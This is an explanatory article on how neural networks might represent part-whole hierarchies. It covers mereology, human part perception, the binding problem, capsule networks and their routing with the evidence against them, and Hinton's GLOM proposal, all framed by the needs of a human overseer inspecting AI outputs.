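# Learning part-whole hierarchies in neural networks and why it matters for oversight

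## What are parts and wholes, and why are they hard for a neural network?

In a part-whole hierarchy, wholes have parts, those parts have parts of their own, and so on. A car has wheels and a wheel has bolts; a plan has steps, and most steps have smaller steps. People divide nearly everything this way. A neural network, the kind of trained system behind today's image recognisers and chatbots, starts from a grid of pixels or a string of word fragments, with no marks to show where one part ends and the next begins. Some researchers have tried to build networks that recover the hierarchy, while others have looked inside ordinary networks to see whether they learn it unaided.

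Suppose a factory inspector photographs a circular saw and asks a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) whether the saw still has its guard. To answer well, the model has to treat the guard as a part of this particular saw that can be missing while the rest is present. A model that has only learned that saws come with guards will answer yes even when the photo shows a bare blade. Researchers have built a benchmark that tests models on missing parts like this. An overseer (a person, or a system acting for people, that checks what an AI system does or proposes to do) faces much the same problem when looking for the one dangerous step in a long plan.

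### What "part of" means

Philosophers call the theory of parts and wholes mereology, and its basic relation parthood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) sets out the usual axioms. Write Pxy for "x is part of y". Call x a proper part of y (PPxy) when x is part of y and is not y itself, and let x and y overlap (Oxy) when they have a part in common. Then:

- Reflexivity, Pxx. Everything is part of itself, so the saw counts as part of the saw.
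- Antisymmetry, (Pxy ∧ Pyx) → x = y. No two things are parts of each other. The blade is part of the saw, so the saw is not part of the blade.
- Transitivity, (Pxy ∧ Pyz) → Pxz. A tooth is part of the blade and the blade is part of the saw, so the tooth is part of the saw.
- Weak supplementation, PPxy → ∃z(Pzy ∧ ¬Ozx). If the handle is a proper part of a mug, then the mug has some further part, such as its bowl, that shares nothing with the handle.

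Reflexivity is mostly a bookkeeping convention, like the "or equal" in "less than or equal to". Anyone who finds it odd can start from proper parthood instead. The first three axioms make parthood a partial order, but many partial orders have nothing to do with parts, such as the whole numbers under "less than or equal to". Supplementation rules out a whole with only one proper part. It also makes antisymmetry redundant. If two different things were parts of each other, supplementation would require one to have a part that doesn't overlap the other. But by transitivity, every part of one would also be a part of the other, so no such part could exist.

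Each of the four can be disputed, and supplementation has trouble with cases like the inspector's. While the guard is on, the remainder, meaning everything in the saw except the guard, is a proper part of the saw, and the guard supplements it. Once the guard is unscrewed, most people would say the saw still exists, and the remainder seems to exist too, but nothing is left to make up the difference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces puzzles of this form back to the Stoics. Some philosophers reply that the two things have become one, some that the remainder has ceased to exist or never existed, and some give up supplementation.

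The axioms also don't settle when several things make up a whole. In *When Are Objects Parts?*, van Inwagen (1987) named this the Special Composition Question. By his definition, some objects compose y when they are all parts of y, no two of them overlap, and every part of y overlaps at least one of them. Contact seems a natural answer to the question of what makes objects compose something. But on that theory, when two people shake hands, a new object shaped like a statue of two people shaking hands comes into existence, and it perishes when they let go. Van Inwagen finds this unbelievable, though he admits that he knows of nothing more plausible from which to prove it false. He then considers fastening, the relation between a nut and the bolt it is threaded on. His own answer, as Sider (1993) reports it in *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk*, is that several things compose something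 only if their activity constitutes a life, which implies that there are no saws. At the other extreme, some philosophers hold that any things that do not overlap compose something, however scattered they are.

Philosophers have no agreed list of wholes, so researchers can't use one to grade a neural network's answers. They have to rely on how people actually divide things into parts, which gives them several standards because people do this in different ways.

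### Parts, kinds and six sorts of "part of"

"Part of" is easy to confuse with "kind of" because both relations are transitive and both can be drawn as trees. A circular saw is a kind of saw, while a blade is part of one. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, point out that nobody would call a wheel a kind of car, but that the distinction is less clear for activities and abstract nouns. Frying, for example, is arguably both a part of cooking and a type of it. The two relations also support different inferences. Wings are parts of birds and birds are creatures, so wings are parts of creatures, but it does not follow that wings are creatures.

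Winston and colleagues argued that "part of" covers six relations in English. They distinguished these relations by three tests, which ask whether the part's function fixes its position in the whole, whether the part is the same kind of thing as the whole, and whether the part could in principle be detached.

| Relation | Example | Position fixed by function | Same sort of thing as the whole | Detachable |
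|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component and object | handle, cup | yes | no | yes |
| Member and collection | tree, forest | no | no | yes |
| Portion and mass | slice, pie | no | yes | yes |
| Stuff and object | steel, bike | no | no | no |
| Feature and activity | paying, shopping | yes | no | no |
| Place and area | Everglades, Florida | no | yes | no |

The fifth row is the one that bears on plans, since people divide actions into parts too.

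The taxonomy was meant to explain why transitivity sometimes seems to fail. A finger is part of a musician's hand and the hand is part of the musician, so the finger is part of the musician. The musician is part of an orchestra, yet the finger is not part of the orchestra. LibreTexts' *Part Whole Relations* gives students a nearly identical puzzle about the musician's hand. Winston and colleagues argue that the meaning of "part" changes halfway through. The finger is a component of the musician, whereas the musician is a member of the orchestra, and with those narrower words the conclusion no longer seems to follow. They hold that transitivity works as long as an argument uses only one of the six relations.

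They support this with an invalid argument for each of the fifteen possible pairs of the six relations. Some are less convincing than the orchestra example. In one, a tree is part of the Black Forest and the Black Forest is part of Germany, but the tree is supposedly not part of Germany, which many readers would dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a more conservative explanation, in which parthood in the broad sense is always transitive and the relation that fails to be transitive is a narrower one, such as being a functional part or a direct part. A door handle is a functional part of the door, and the door is a functional part of the house, but the handle has no function for the house as a whole.

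On either diagnosis, a question about parts has no single answer until someone specifies which relation "part" means. A guard lying in a drawer is still one of the saw's parts in the sense used by the manual's parts list. A sticker on the housing is attached to the saw but isn't a part of it. The inspector wants to know whether a component is in its working position on this particular saw, and the word "part" conveys only some of that.

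### How people find parts

People see parts in objects without consulting any theory. In *Parts of recognition*, Hoffman and Richards (1984) asked how this helps a visual system and what rule it might follow. They argued that parts help because a viewer never sees the whole of an object at once but can still recognise it from the parts in view. Parts also help with objects that bend. A stored template of an open hand matches a fist badly, but a list of fingers and a palm, with the spatial relations between them, can describe both.

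Their rule comes from geometry. When two solid shapes are pushed into each other, their surfaces almost always meet in a concave crease, as a candle does with a cake. So a visual system can divide a shape into parts by cutting along its concave creases or, where the surface is smooth, along the lines where it curves inward most sharply. They called this the minima rule. It can be tested on a line drawing of a staircase that flips between two readings. When the staircase flips, every concave edge becomes convex, so the boundaries between steps should move. They do, and two dots that appeared to lie on one step now appear to lie on two different steps. The rule doesn't always settle where the whole cut should go. An L-shaped block has a single concave edge, at its inside corner, and people find three different ways of completing the cut equally reasonable.

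That last case shows a gap in the minima rule, which gives the points on an outline where a cut should begin or end, but not which points to join. Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman proposed that people prefer the shortest cut available, other things being equal, and tested the idea in five experiments. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, also divided objects at deep concavities but added a fixed set of shapes for the pieces. He proposed that people recognise an object as an arrangement of simple solids, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones, drawn from at most 36 types, which he called geons. Hoffman and Richards had argued against defining parts by their shapes, saying that many objects do not consist of cylinders and cones.

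All of these proposals concern shape. They would probably identify the guard on a saw, since it meets the housing in a crease, but they don't explain what the guard is for. A component, in Winston's sense, is defined by its function. People use more than outlines. When asked to list an object's properties, they name its parts alongside its other attributes, a result that Winston and colleagues credit partly to a 1984 paper by Tversky and Hemenway.

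Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the main figures in research on neural networks and parts, devised a demonstration that the choice of parts changes what a person can see in an object. In *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery* (Hinton, 1979), participants imagine a wire cube sitting squarely on a table, then imagine turning it so that it balances on one corner, with the diagonally opposite corner directly above. They put one fingertip where the top corner would be and point to the remaining corners with the other hand.

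Hinton tried this on more than twenty people, many of them vision researchers, and only one got it right. Most pointed to four corners, often in a level square halfway up, which together with the top and bottom corners would make an octahedron, or two pyramids joined base to base. A cube has eight corners, so there are six besides the top and bottom. They form a zigzag ring, alternately one third and two thirds of the way up.

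Hinton's explanation is that people store a cube as a hierarchy of parts arranged along a chosen up-down direction. Usually, the edges run along that direction or at right angles to it. If the long diagonal is the up-down direction instead, the same wire cube divides into a tripod of three edges at the top, an upturned tripod at the bottom, and six edges zigzagging between them. The evidence is informal, since the task was tried on acquaintances with small changes of wording, and it is better evidence that people find the task hard than of why they do. Still, readers can try the task themselves, and the failure is hard to explain if a mental image is simply a picture that one can rotate.

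Even a single viewer can sensibly divide the cube or the L-shaped block in more than one way. People also classify the part-whole relation itself differently. Chaffin, Herrmann and Winston (1988) asked volunteers to sort examples of the relation. The volunteers' groupings fell into three broad types (part-whole proper, stuff, and phase), the first of which split into eight more, whereas the same researchers had published a list of six types a year earlier. This difference between theorists and ordinary speakers suggests that the boundaries between types are not sharp. Both groups worked in English, so the result cannot show how speakers of other languages divide things.

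### What a neural network has to work with

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron computes a number, its activity, from the activities of neurons in the layer before. Every connection has a weight that sets how much one neuron influences the next. Training adjusts the weights, which then normally stay the same for every input. The activities of a group of neurons form a list of numbers called an embedding, which represents a word, an object, or a patch, one of the small squares into which some vision networks cut an image. Many current networks, called transformers, also use attention, which updates each embedding by mixing in some of the others. For each input, the network computes anew how much of each to mix in.

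Two features of this design make parts difficult.

The first is called binding, which means keeping the features of one object together and separate from those of other objects. Suppose a network has four neurons that stand for red, blue, square and circle, each with activity 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. A red square gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle gives (0, 1, 0, 1). If both are present and their activities add, the result is (1, 1, 1, 1). A red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), and a blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0), give the same sum, so no later layer that receives only these four numbers can tell the two scenes apart. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) illustrate the same problem with apples and pears in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. It is known as the superposition catastrophe, and Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, described a simple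 form of it in 1961.

The catastrophe could occur when the inspector examines a bench with two saws and one guard. A network that registers "saw" and "guard" without binding the guard to a particular saw can't report which saw is guarded.

An obvious fix is to have a neuron for each combination, one for red squares and another for red circles. Ten colours and ten shapes would then need a hundred neurons instead of twenty. Greff and colleagues raise a different objection, that object-specific features lack a common format. If the red-square and red-circle neurons have nothing in common, what the network learns about red things from one does not carry over to the other.

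Their survey describes several ways to keep the shared features and still record the grouping. One, borrowed from neuroscience, has the neurons for "red" and "square" fire in step with each other and out of step with those for "blue" and "circle". This is hard to combine with the usual training method, which needs activities that vary smoothly. Another gives each object a role vector and multiplies it with the object's features to form a matrix. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first scene becomes a matrix with the rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the second has the rows (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The column totals are the same as before, but the matrices differ, so the grouping is preserved. Roles this simple just give each object its own row, usually called a slot.

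Real vision networks handle this better than the four-neuron example suggests, because they keep separate activity for separate locations in the image. If the red square is on the left and the blue circle is on the right, their features never add together. Greff and colleagues count this as a kind of slot too, one that works best for objects that are well separated and about the size of the region each location covers. A saw that fills the picture spreads over many locations, and the network then has to work out which of them belong together. Greff and colleagues also attribute the general failure of networks to reason systematically about new combinations to the binding problem. They were writing about the networks of 2020, and how much of their claim holds for later ones needs to be tested.

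Binding would matter even if objects had no parts. Hierarchy adds a second difficulty, which is that every image has a different parse tree. A parse tree is a tree diagram of one image, sentence or plan, with the whole at the top and its parts below. The tree for a close-up of the saw might divide it into blade, guard and housing, with the handle and trigger under the housing. In the tree for a photograph of the whole workshop, the saw itself is near the bottom.

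An ordinary computer program can build a different tree for each image by allocating memory for every node and storing in each node the addresses of the nodes above and below it. Hinton (2021) explains in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* that a neural network cannot do this. What a neuron does depends on its incoming and outgoing weights, which cannot change from one image to the next, so the network cannot assign an idle group of neurons to stand for "guard" for the next half-second. Hinton grants that one neuron can switch the connection between two others on and off, which lets information take different routes for different images, much as attention does. But he writes that it is still unclear how to create a graph "without the ability to allocate neurons on the fly".

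The remaining option is to allocate neurons in advance, with a group for every type of part that might appear in every region of the image. For each picture, the network switches on only the few groups relevant to that picture, along with the connections between them. Hinton calls this solution "rather cumbersome", after having spent years trying to make it work.

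## Did capsule networks learn trees of parts?

Capsule networks were the main attempt to make that solution work. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents one possible part or object and its properties, such as position. Capsules are arranged in layers, with small parts at the bottom and larger wholes above. The capsules active for an image should form its parse tree, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, compared to a sculpture carved from a rock. If this worked, the factory inspector could look inside the network for an active guard capsule with a strong connection to the capsule for that particular saw.

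### How parts vote for a whole

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang set out the idea in 2011, in networks called transforming autoencoders. These learned to convert pixels into the poses (positions, sizes and orientations) of simple parts. Researchers had to supply the transformation matrices, the tables of numbers that convert one pose into another, but the 2017 network learned its own. Each capsule in that network outputs a vector. The vector's length, always below 1, represents the probability that a part is present, and its direction represents the part's pose and other properties. So when a mouth moves, the mouth capsule's vector should change direction but keep its length.

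Suppose a network has learned that the centre of a face is 3 units above the mouth, an offset of (0, +3), and at an offset of (+1, −1) from one of the eyes. If the mouth is at (4, 2) and the eye is at (3, 6), the network predicts from each of them that a face is centred at (4, 5). Researchers call each prediction a vote. Two votes rarely land on the same spot by accident, so their agreement is good evidence of a face. If the mouth were at (7, 2) instead, its vote would move to (7, 5) while the eye's vote stayed at (4, 5). The picture would still contain a mouth and an eye, but they would no longer be in the right positions to form a face.

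Sliding the whole face sideways moves both votes equally, so they still agree. Rotation is harder. A quarter turn of the original picture anticlockwise about (0, 0) moves the mouth to (−2, 4) and the centre of the face to (−5, 4). Adding the old offset to the mouth's new position gives (−2, 7), which is wrong. But the mouth's pose includes its orientation, so the offset can be turned with the mouth. The offset then becomes (−3, 0), which puts the vote at (−5, 4), the correct centre.

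If poses are written as matrices, multiplying a mouth's pose by a learned matrix predicts the pose of the face. The same matrix should work from every viewpoint, because a mouth's place in a face doesn't depend on where the viewer stands. Sabour and colleagues saw this as the main advantage over convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors all over an image. Convolutional networks handle shifts by design, but they need many more detectors or many more training images to handle rotation and other changes of viewpoint.

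### Routing by agreement

A mouth normally belongs to one face, yet a mouth capsule casts a vote for every capsule in the layer above. Routing is the procedure that decides to which higher capsule each lower capsule sends its output. For a lower capsule i with output uᵢ and a higher capsule j, the procedure of Sabour and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Votes: ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ, where Wᵢⱼ is the learned matrix for that pair of capsules.
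2. Coupling: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ). The scores b start at zero. This formula, called a softmax, turns them into positive shares that add up to 1 for each lower capsule.
3. Total input: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ, the sum of the votes for j, each multiplied by its share.
4. Squashing: vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) × (sⱼ / |sⱼ|). This keeps the direction of the total but brings its length below 1.
5. Update: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ. The product is large when the vote points the same way as the higher capsule's output.

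Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, usually for three passes. The matrices stay fixed after training, but the network recomputes the routing for each image.

For example, a mouth and an eye might each vote for two wholes, a face and a boat. Their votes for the face coincide, but their votes for the boat are at right angles.

| | Face | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth's vote | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Eye's vote | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
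| Total input, with every share at 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Length after squashing | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Output after squashing | (0.80, 0) | (0.47, 0.47) |
| Agreement with each vote, added to b | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| New share from each part | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Length on the next pass | 0.87 | 0.48 |

After one update, each part sends about two thirds of its output to the face capsule. The face capsule's length rises and the boat capsule's falls, so the network has begun to assign both parts to the same parent.

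Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, gave each capsule a separate unit for presence and a 4 × 4 matrix for pose. Their routing uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for finding clusters in data. Each higher capsule fits a bell curve to the votes it receives and becomes more active the more tightly they cluster. The procedure then assigns more of each part to the active higher capsules whose curves make its vote probable, and repeats. In the example of the moved mouth, the two votes have horizontal positions of 7 and 4, so their standard deviation is 1.5 units, up from zero before the move.

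Stacked capsule autoencoders, which Kosiorek, Sabour, Teh and Hinton introduced in 2019, predict parts from objects, whereas earlier capsule networks predicted objects from parts. One network finds parts by rebuilding the image from small learned templates. A second network accounts for those parts with a smaller set of objects, each of which predicts the poses of its parts. The system learns without labels and has no repeated routing passes.

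### The early results

The 2017 network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images. It had 1,152 capsules for fragments of digits and ten for whole digits. Routing ran only between these two layers, so any tree it built could have only one level of parts.

| Test | Capsule network | Convolutional network for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, error | 0.25% | 0.39% |
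| Two overlapping digits, error | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| affNIST, accuracy | 79% | 66% |

The affNIST images are MNIST digits that have been slightly rotated, stretched and shifted. Of these distortions, both networks had trained only on shifts. On smallNORB, which contains images of a few objects from many angles, the capsule network's 2.7% error was on par with the best results of the time. Hinton and colleagues later reported that EM routing made 45% fewer errors on smallNORB than the best earlier system.

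The best evidence that routing helped came from overlapping digits, where the error fell from 7.5% with one routing pass to 5.2% with three. On single digits, extra passes made almost no difference. Sabour and colleagues also trained the network to redraw a digit from its capsule's output. It could redraw each of two overlapping digits separately, and in hard cases it assigned one pixel to both. This is a form of binding, though it concerns whole digits rather than their parts.

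Capsule networks showed an early sign of trouble on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. An ensemble of seven had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the backgrounds. A capsule network tends to account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 were too varied for a network of reasonable size to model.

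These tests all measured how well the network classified or redrew images, and a network could do well on every one of them without forming a parse tree.

### Looking for the tree

In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested whether capsules form a tree of parts. They trained 81 architectures on digits and 40 on CIFAR-10, with up to eight layers of routing so that a deeper tree could form. They reasoned that if capsules form a tree, a part's connections should depend on the image, since a loop belongs to a 6 in one picture and a 9 in another, and a capsule's length should stay the same when the viewpoint changes.

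To measure the first, they recorded how a capsule divided its output among the n capsules above it over many images, and took the standard deviation of each target's share. They compared this with perfect routing, in which a capsule sends all its output to one target per image and uses all n targets equally often across images. Each standard deviation is then √((1 − 1/n)/n), or 0.35 for seven targets. They scaled the result so that perfect routing scores n and a route that never changes scores 0.

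Mitterreiter and colleagues' main example had five layers of capsules, with 16 in each of the first four and ten in the last. Capsules in the second layer had about seven working targets but scored only 1.72, and those in the third had about six and scored 1.79. On this scale, a capsule that switched evenly between just two of seven targets would score 2.9. They concluded that the routes were almost static. Scores were higher in the first layer (4.50) and the fourth (3.78), and they attribute the fourth layer's score to the training labels, which act directly on the layer above. Low scores could also come from capsules that always spread their output thinly over several targets, but that isn't a tree either, since each part in a tree has one parent.

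An earlier study seems to contradict the 2023 result. Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, took a network of the 2017 design, rounded its coupling shares to a few levels and recorded the whole pattern for each image. They found 8,147 different patterns in 10,000 test images. The two results are probably compatible. Each pattern covers more than a thousand shares, so a small change in any of them can create a new pattern, while the 2023 measure depends on how much each share varies. The networks also differed in depth. In any case, a network that parsed digits into parts should produce fewer patterns than this, since many handwritten 4s have the same strokes in the same arrangement.

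Renzulli and colleagues considered the routing too irregular to interpret, so they removed some of the network's weights to make the routing patterns fewer and more stable. In a later thesis, *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024), Renzulli argued that capsules with more regular patterns capture part-whole relationships more concisely. But regularity alone can't show that a network has captured these relationships, because a network that always divides its output equally has only one pattern and has learned nothing about parts.

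The 2023 study also found that many capsules were dead, meaning that their length stayed close to zero for every image. In the five-layer example, 7% of capsules in the second layer were dead, 56% in the third and 63% in the fourth. In one larger network, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead. In the bottom layer, however, all the capsules were active for every image, so none of them could indicate a part that only some images contain.

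Mitterreiter and colleagues trace the deaths to a vanishing gradient. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if that weight changed slightly. The gradient for a capsule's outgoing weights is proportional to the capsule's activity, and the gradient for its activity is proportional to those weights. Once the activity and the weights are both close to zero, their gradients are too small for either to recover. This doesn't happen in the top layer because the training labels act on it directly. In their experiments, a capsule that died never became active again.

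In capsule routing, each lower capsule splits its output among the higher ones, so a higher capsule can end up with almost nothing. Attention, the mechanism in transformers, avoids this because each receiving embedding takes a weighted average of the inputs, with weights that always add up to 1.

A hierarchy needs several levels, so the effect of depth matters more for capsule networks than for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, the best network with two layers of routing reached 79% accuracy, the best with four reached 69%, and the best with six reached 43%.

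For the viewpoint test, the researchers rotated, stretched, scaled or shifted images and compared each capsule's lengths before and after. In every layer below the top, the match got steadily worse as the changes grew. They found the same in the original 2017 design, but that result is weaker evidence because each low-level capsule in that design receives input from only one region of the image, so moving a stroke should switch one capsule off and another on. This explanation doesn't apply to the newer networks, where every capsule could receive information from the whole image.

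The networks still classified about 99% of ordinary digits correctly, so they must have encoded the information they needed. But they apparently didn't use a separate capsule for each part, with the capsule's parent depending on the image.

### What routing contributes

If routing assigned parts to wholes, removing it should lower accuracy. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) tested this by replacing each of five routing methods, including the 2017 method and EM routing, with equal or random connections. On CIFAR-10, the 2017 method scored 88.4% with three passes, against 90.9% with equal connections. Only one of the five methods beat both replacements, and by less than the variation between runs. Networks trained with routing also did about as well on smallNORB when it was switched off for the test. The capsules in these experiments sat on top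 of a 34-layer convolutional network, which may already have done most of the processing needed to classify the images, but routing did not help with a much shallower network either.

Paik and colleagues also found that routing reinforces itself. A vote that agrees with a higher capsule gets a bigger share, which pulls that capsule closer to the vote and increases the agreement again. In the face and boat example, the face's share grows from 0.50 to 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97 in three updates. After ten passes, most connections in their networks were close to 0 and a few were close to 1. Routing would produce this pattern, which looks like a tree with one parent per part, from a slight initial preference as readily as from good evidence. More passes also tended to reduce accuracy.

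Gu and Tresp (2019) argued in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* that routing is dispensable. The total input to a higher capsule is Σᵢ cᵢⱼWᵢⱼuᵢ, so training can fold each share cᵢⱼ into its matrix, giving W′ᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼWᵢⱼ. This is exact only if each share is the same for every image, and real parsing would need shares that vary. The argument therefore holds best for nearly static routes, like those Mitterreiter and colleagues later measured.

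Gu and Tresp then dropped routing and used one set of matrices for all the lower capsules. In the 2017 design, each lower capsule has its own matrices, which learn only from what appears in that capsule's region during training. Sharing the matrices raised accuracy on affNIST from 79% to 93.21%.

The 2017 comparison also used a weak baseline. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) built a simple convolutional network that, like most such networks, averages its features over the whole image before classifying it. It reached 94.11% on affNIST with less than half the capsule network's parameters. Adding routing to the improved capsule network lowered its accuracy from about 93.6% to 90.1%.

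Routing did help with overlapping digits, raising accuracy from about 90.1% to 93.3%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the extra flexibility that routing gives the network. They also found that a convolutional network with larger feature detectors outperformed capsules, with 97.11% accuracy against 95.18%. So the advantage reported in 2017 was real for the two networks compared then, but a network can match it without learning a tree of parts.

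Some of the evidence on routing is more favourable. *RobCaps* (2023) reports that capsule networks withstood distortions of CIFAR-10 images better than deeper conventional networks, though it adds that the design's three-dimensional convolutional layer might explain some of the improvement. Mitterreiter and colleagues say that equal connections beat routing on both of their datasets, but their figures support this only for affNIST, where the best network scored 88% with routing and 92% without. On CIFAR-10, routing equalled or beat equal connections in all the leading networks they list.

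Capsule networks had much more trouble with large photographs. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, the best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find in the literature had reached 60.07% accuracy, while the leading transformers and convolutional networks of the time scored about 90%. One reason is that the 2017 design needs a separate matrix for each pair of lower and higher capsules. These matrices contain 1.5 million numbers for MNIST. For ImageNet, the routing layer alone would need 44 billion.

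### The idea and its implementations

A defender of capsules can reply that this evidence counts only against particular networks, not against the idea itself, and Mitterreiter and colleagues largely agree. They conclude that the 2017 network "is not a sufficient implementation of the capsule idea". They also point out that capsules have no formal definition, which makes it hard to say which later networks count as capsule networks. They expect other designs with softmax routing to have similar problems, but did not test them all. Stacked capsule autoencoders do not use softmax routing, and Gu and colleagues list them at 92.21% on affNIST.

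The reply is fair, but it leaves the idea with little support. The main evidence for the idea was the early accuracy results, which simpler networks have since matched or beaten. Without a definition, it is also hard to say what result would count against the idea.

Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, made the question easier to test. They define inferring a part-whole hierarchy as finding every part and whole in an image, with its type and pose. A network must then find parts in the image and find wholes from those parts. They generated images in which lines make up characters and characters make up words, so they always knew the right answer.

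Levi and van der Wilk found that the 2017 capsule network needed more training examples than a small modern convolutional network to classify single objects in images. When they gave both networks information about the parts, from a separate network that had learned to find lines, both improved and performed about equally well. The capsule network's main weakness was therefore in finding parts, which its designers had left to ordinary convolutional layers. But it was no better than the convolutional network at getting from parts to wholes, which it was designed to do.

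A network built from attention, with no capsules, received a shuffled list of the lines from one to three characters and had to work out each character's type and pose. With at least two layers of attention, it had less than a tenth of the error of any alternative. This shows that a network can learn to assemble wholes when someone supplies the parts and the correct answers, but not that it would do so without that help or with photographs.

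Work on capsules continues, mostly on small images. Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MSPCaps*, combine features at three scales and match fine capsules with coarse ones from the same region. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10, and sets of clothing and house-number images, and report better accuracy than other capsule networks and more resistance to deliberately misleading images. They describe the matches as the best pairs of part and whole, but higher accuracy would not show that the pairs correspond to parts a person would recognise.

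Others have given up routing. Hinton dropped it in his 2021 proposal, GLOM, and *Modern GLOM* (2026) argues that routing N parts to M wholes takes N × M decisions, more than training can be expected to get right. For the 2017 network, that would be 11,520 decisions per digit. The most direct recent test for a hierarchy in photographs used slots, which, unlike capsules, are interchangeable. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) found that two-level slot models located only about 2% of the parts that people had marked.

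## Can a network represent a tree without building one?

Hinton's 2021 proposal, GLOM, drops both routing and the idea that each capsule, a group of neurons, should stand for one type of part. Hinton objects that this idea forces a decision about whether a car's headlight and an eye are different parts. If they share a capsule, its activity can't indicate whether the whole is a car or a face, but if they have separate capsules, the network can't use what they have in common, such as appearing in level pairs at the front of something.

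In GLOM, every location in the image has neurons that can represent any part. The same neurons represent an eye and a headlight with different but partly similar vectors. Hinton compares this to the body, where every cell carries the whole genome but different genes are active in liver and brain cells. He also warns that the paper "does not describe a working system", though others have since tried to build one from its design.

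### Columns and islands

Each location in the image has a column of about five embeddings, one for each level of the hierarchy. A column over a nostril might hold vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. All columns use the same weights. GLOM treats a still image as a series of identical frames, and at each step it recomputes every embedding as a weighted average of four contributions:

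1. A bottom-up prediction from the level below in the same column. A nostril in a certain pose implies a nose in a certain pose.
2. A top-down prediction from the level above, which also depends on the location. The same face vector predicts a nose at one location and a mouth at another.
3. The embedding's own previous value.
4. An average of the embeddings at the same level in nearby columns, which gives more weight to those that are already similar.

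Suppose this process has run on a picture of a face until it settled. Two numbers per embedding are enough to show the pattern at six locations, though real embeddings would have far more.

| Location | Nostril level | Nose level | Face level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, nostril | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 2, nostril | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 3, tip of the nose | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 4, upper lip | (−1, 0) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
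| 5, upper lip | (−1, 0) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| 6, lower lip | (0, −1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |

Hinton calls a set of locations with nearly identical vectors an island. The table has four islands at the nostril level, two at the nose level and one at the face level, and these seven islands are the nodes of the parse tree. Reading across the row for location 1 shows what the nostril belongs to. For a different picture, the same neurons would hold different vectors, and the islands would have different borders and form a different tree. GLOM therefore doesn't need to allocate neurons on the fly or reserve a group for every possible part.

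The vectors include pose, so two saws on a bench would have different vectors at the object level. The inspector could tell which saw a guard belongs to by reading up the column at the guard's location. A missing guard is harder to detect because it has no location. The only sign would be that there is no guard island among the saw's locations.

Hinton expects islands to be easy to find even if nobody can work out what the individual neurons represent, which is the design's main attraction for an overseer. But each location has only one vector per level, so GLOM can't represent two overlapping ways of dividing an object, such as a saw, at once.

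### Ambiguous parts

In a capsule network with EM routing, a part's vote for the pose of the whole stays fixed, and routing changes only how much the vote counts. This is a problem when the part is ambiguous. For example, a circle that represents an eye has no orientation, and the position of the face depends on whether it is the left or right eye. In GLOM, the prediction can start out vague and become more precise as information arrives from other levels and locations.

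An ordinary transformer could let a possible nose look for a mouth in the right place. But the nose would need one query for a mouth and another for an eye, each adjusted for the expected position. Hinton keeps the voting used in capsules instead, so GLOM only has to compare the parts' predictions of the face, and it can do so with a much simpler form of attention. Location x gives location y the weight

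w = exp(β Lₓ · Lᵧ) / Σ_z exp(β Lₓ · L_z),

where L is the embedding at that level, z runs over all the locations that x attends to, and β sets how strongly the average favours similar vectors.

Suppose β = 1 and three locations have the vectors (2, 0), (1.5, 1) and (0, 2). In the first location's average, its own vector has a weight of 0.72, the second location's has 0.27 and the third's has 0.01. After one round of averaging at every location, the vectors are (1.84, 0.29), (1.48, 0.76) and (0.21, 1.85). The first two locations have begun to form an island. The distance between their vectors has fallen by almost half, from 1.12 to 0.59, while the distance between the second and third has only fallen from 1.80 to 1.68.

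### The risk of collapse

With this averaging alone, all three vectors would eventually become the same, because every weight is above zero. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified model of attention in which the embeddings are points on a sphere. If they all start within one hemisphere, they converge exponentially fast to a single cluster. In GLOM, the bottom-up predictions should counteract this, because they keep adding information specific to each location.

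Training adds a similar risk. Hinton suggests training GLOM to fill in missing regions of images, with an extra reward when each embedding agrees with the predictions of it. But a network can also get that reward by making all its embeddings tiny, and therefore alike, and using very large weights to rebuild the image from them.

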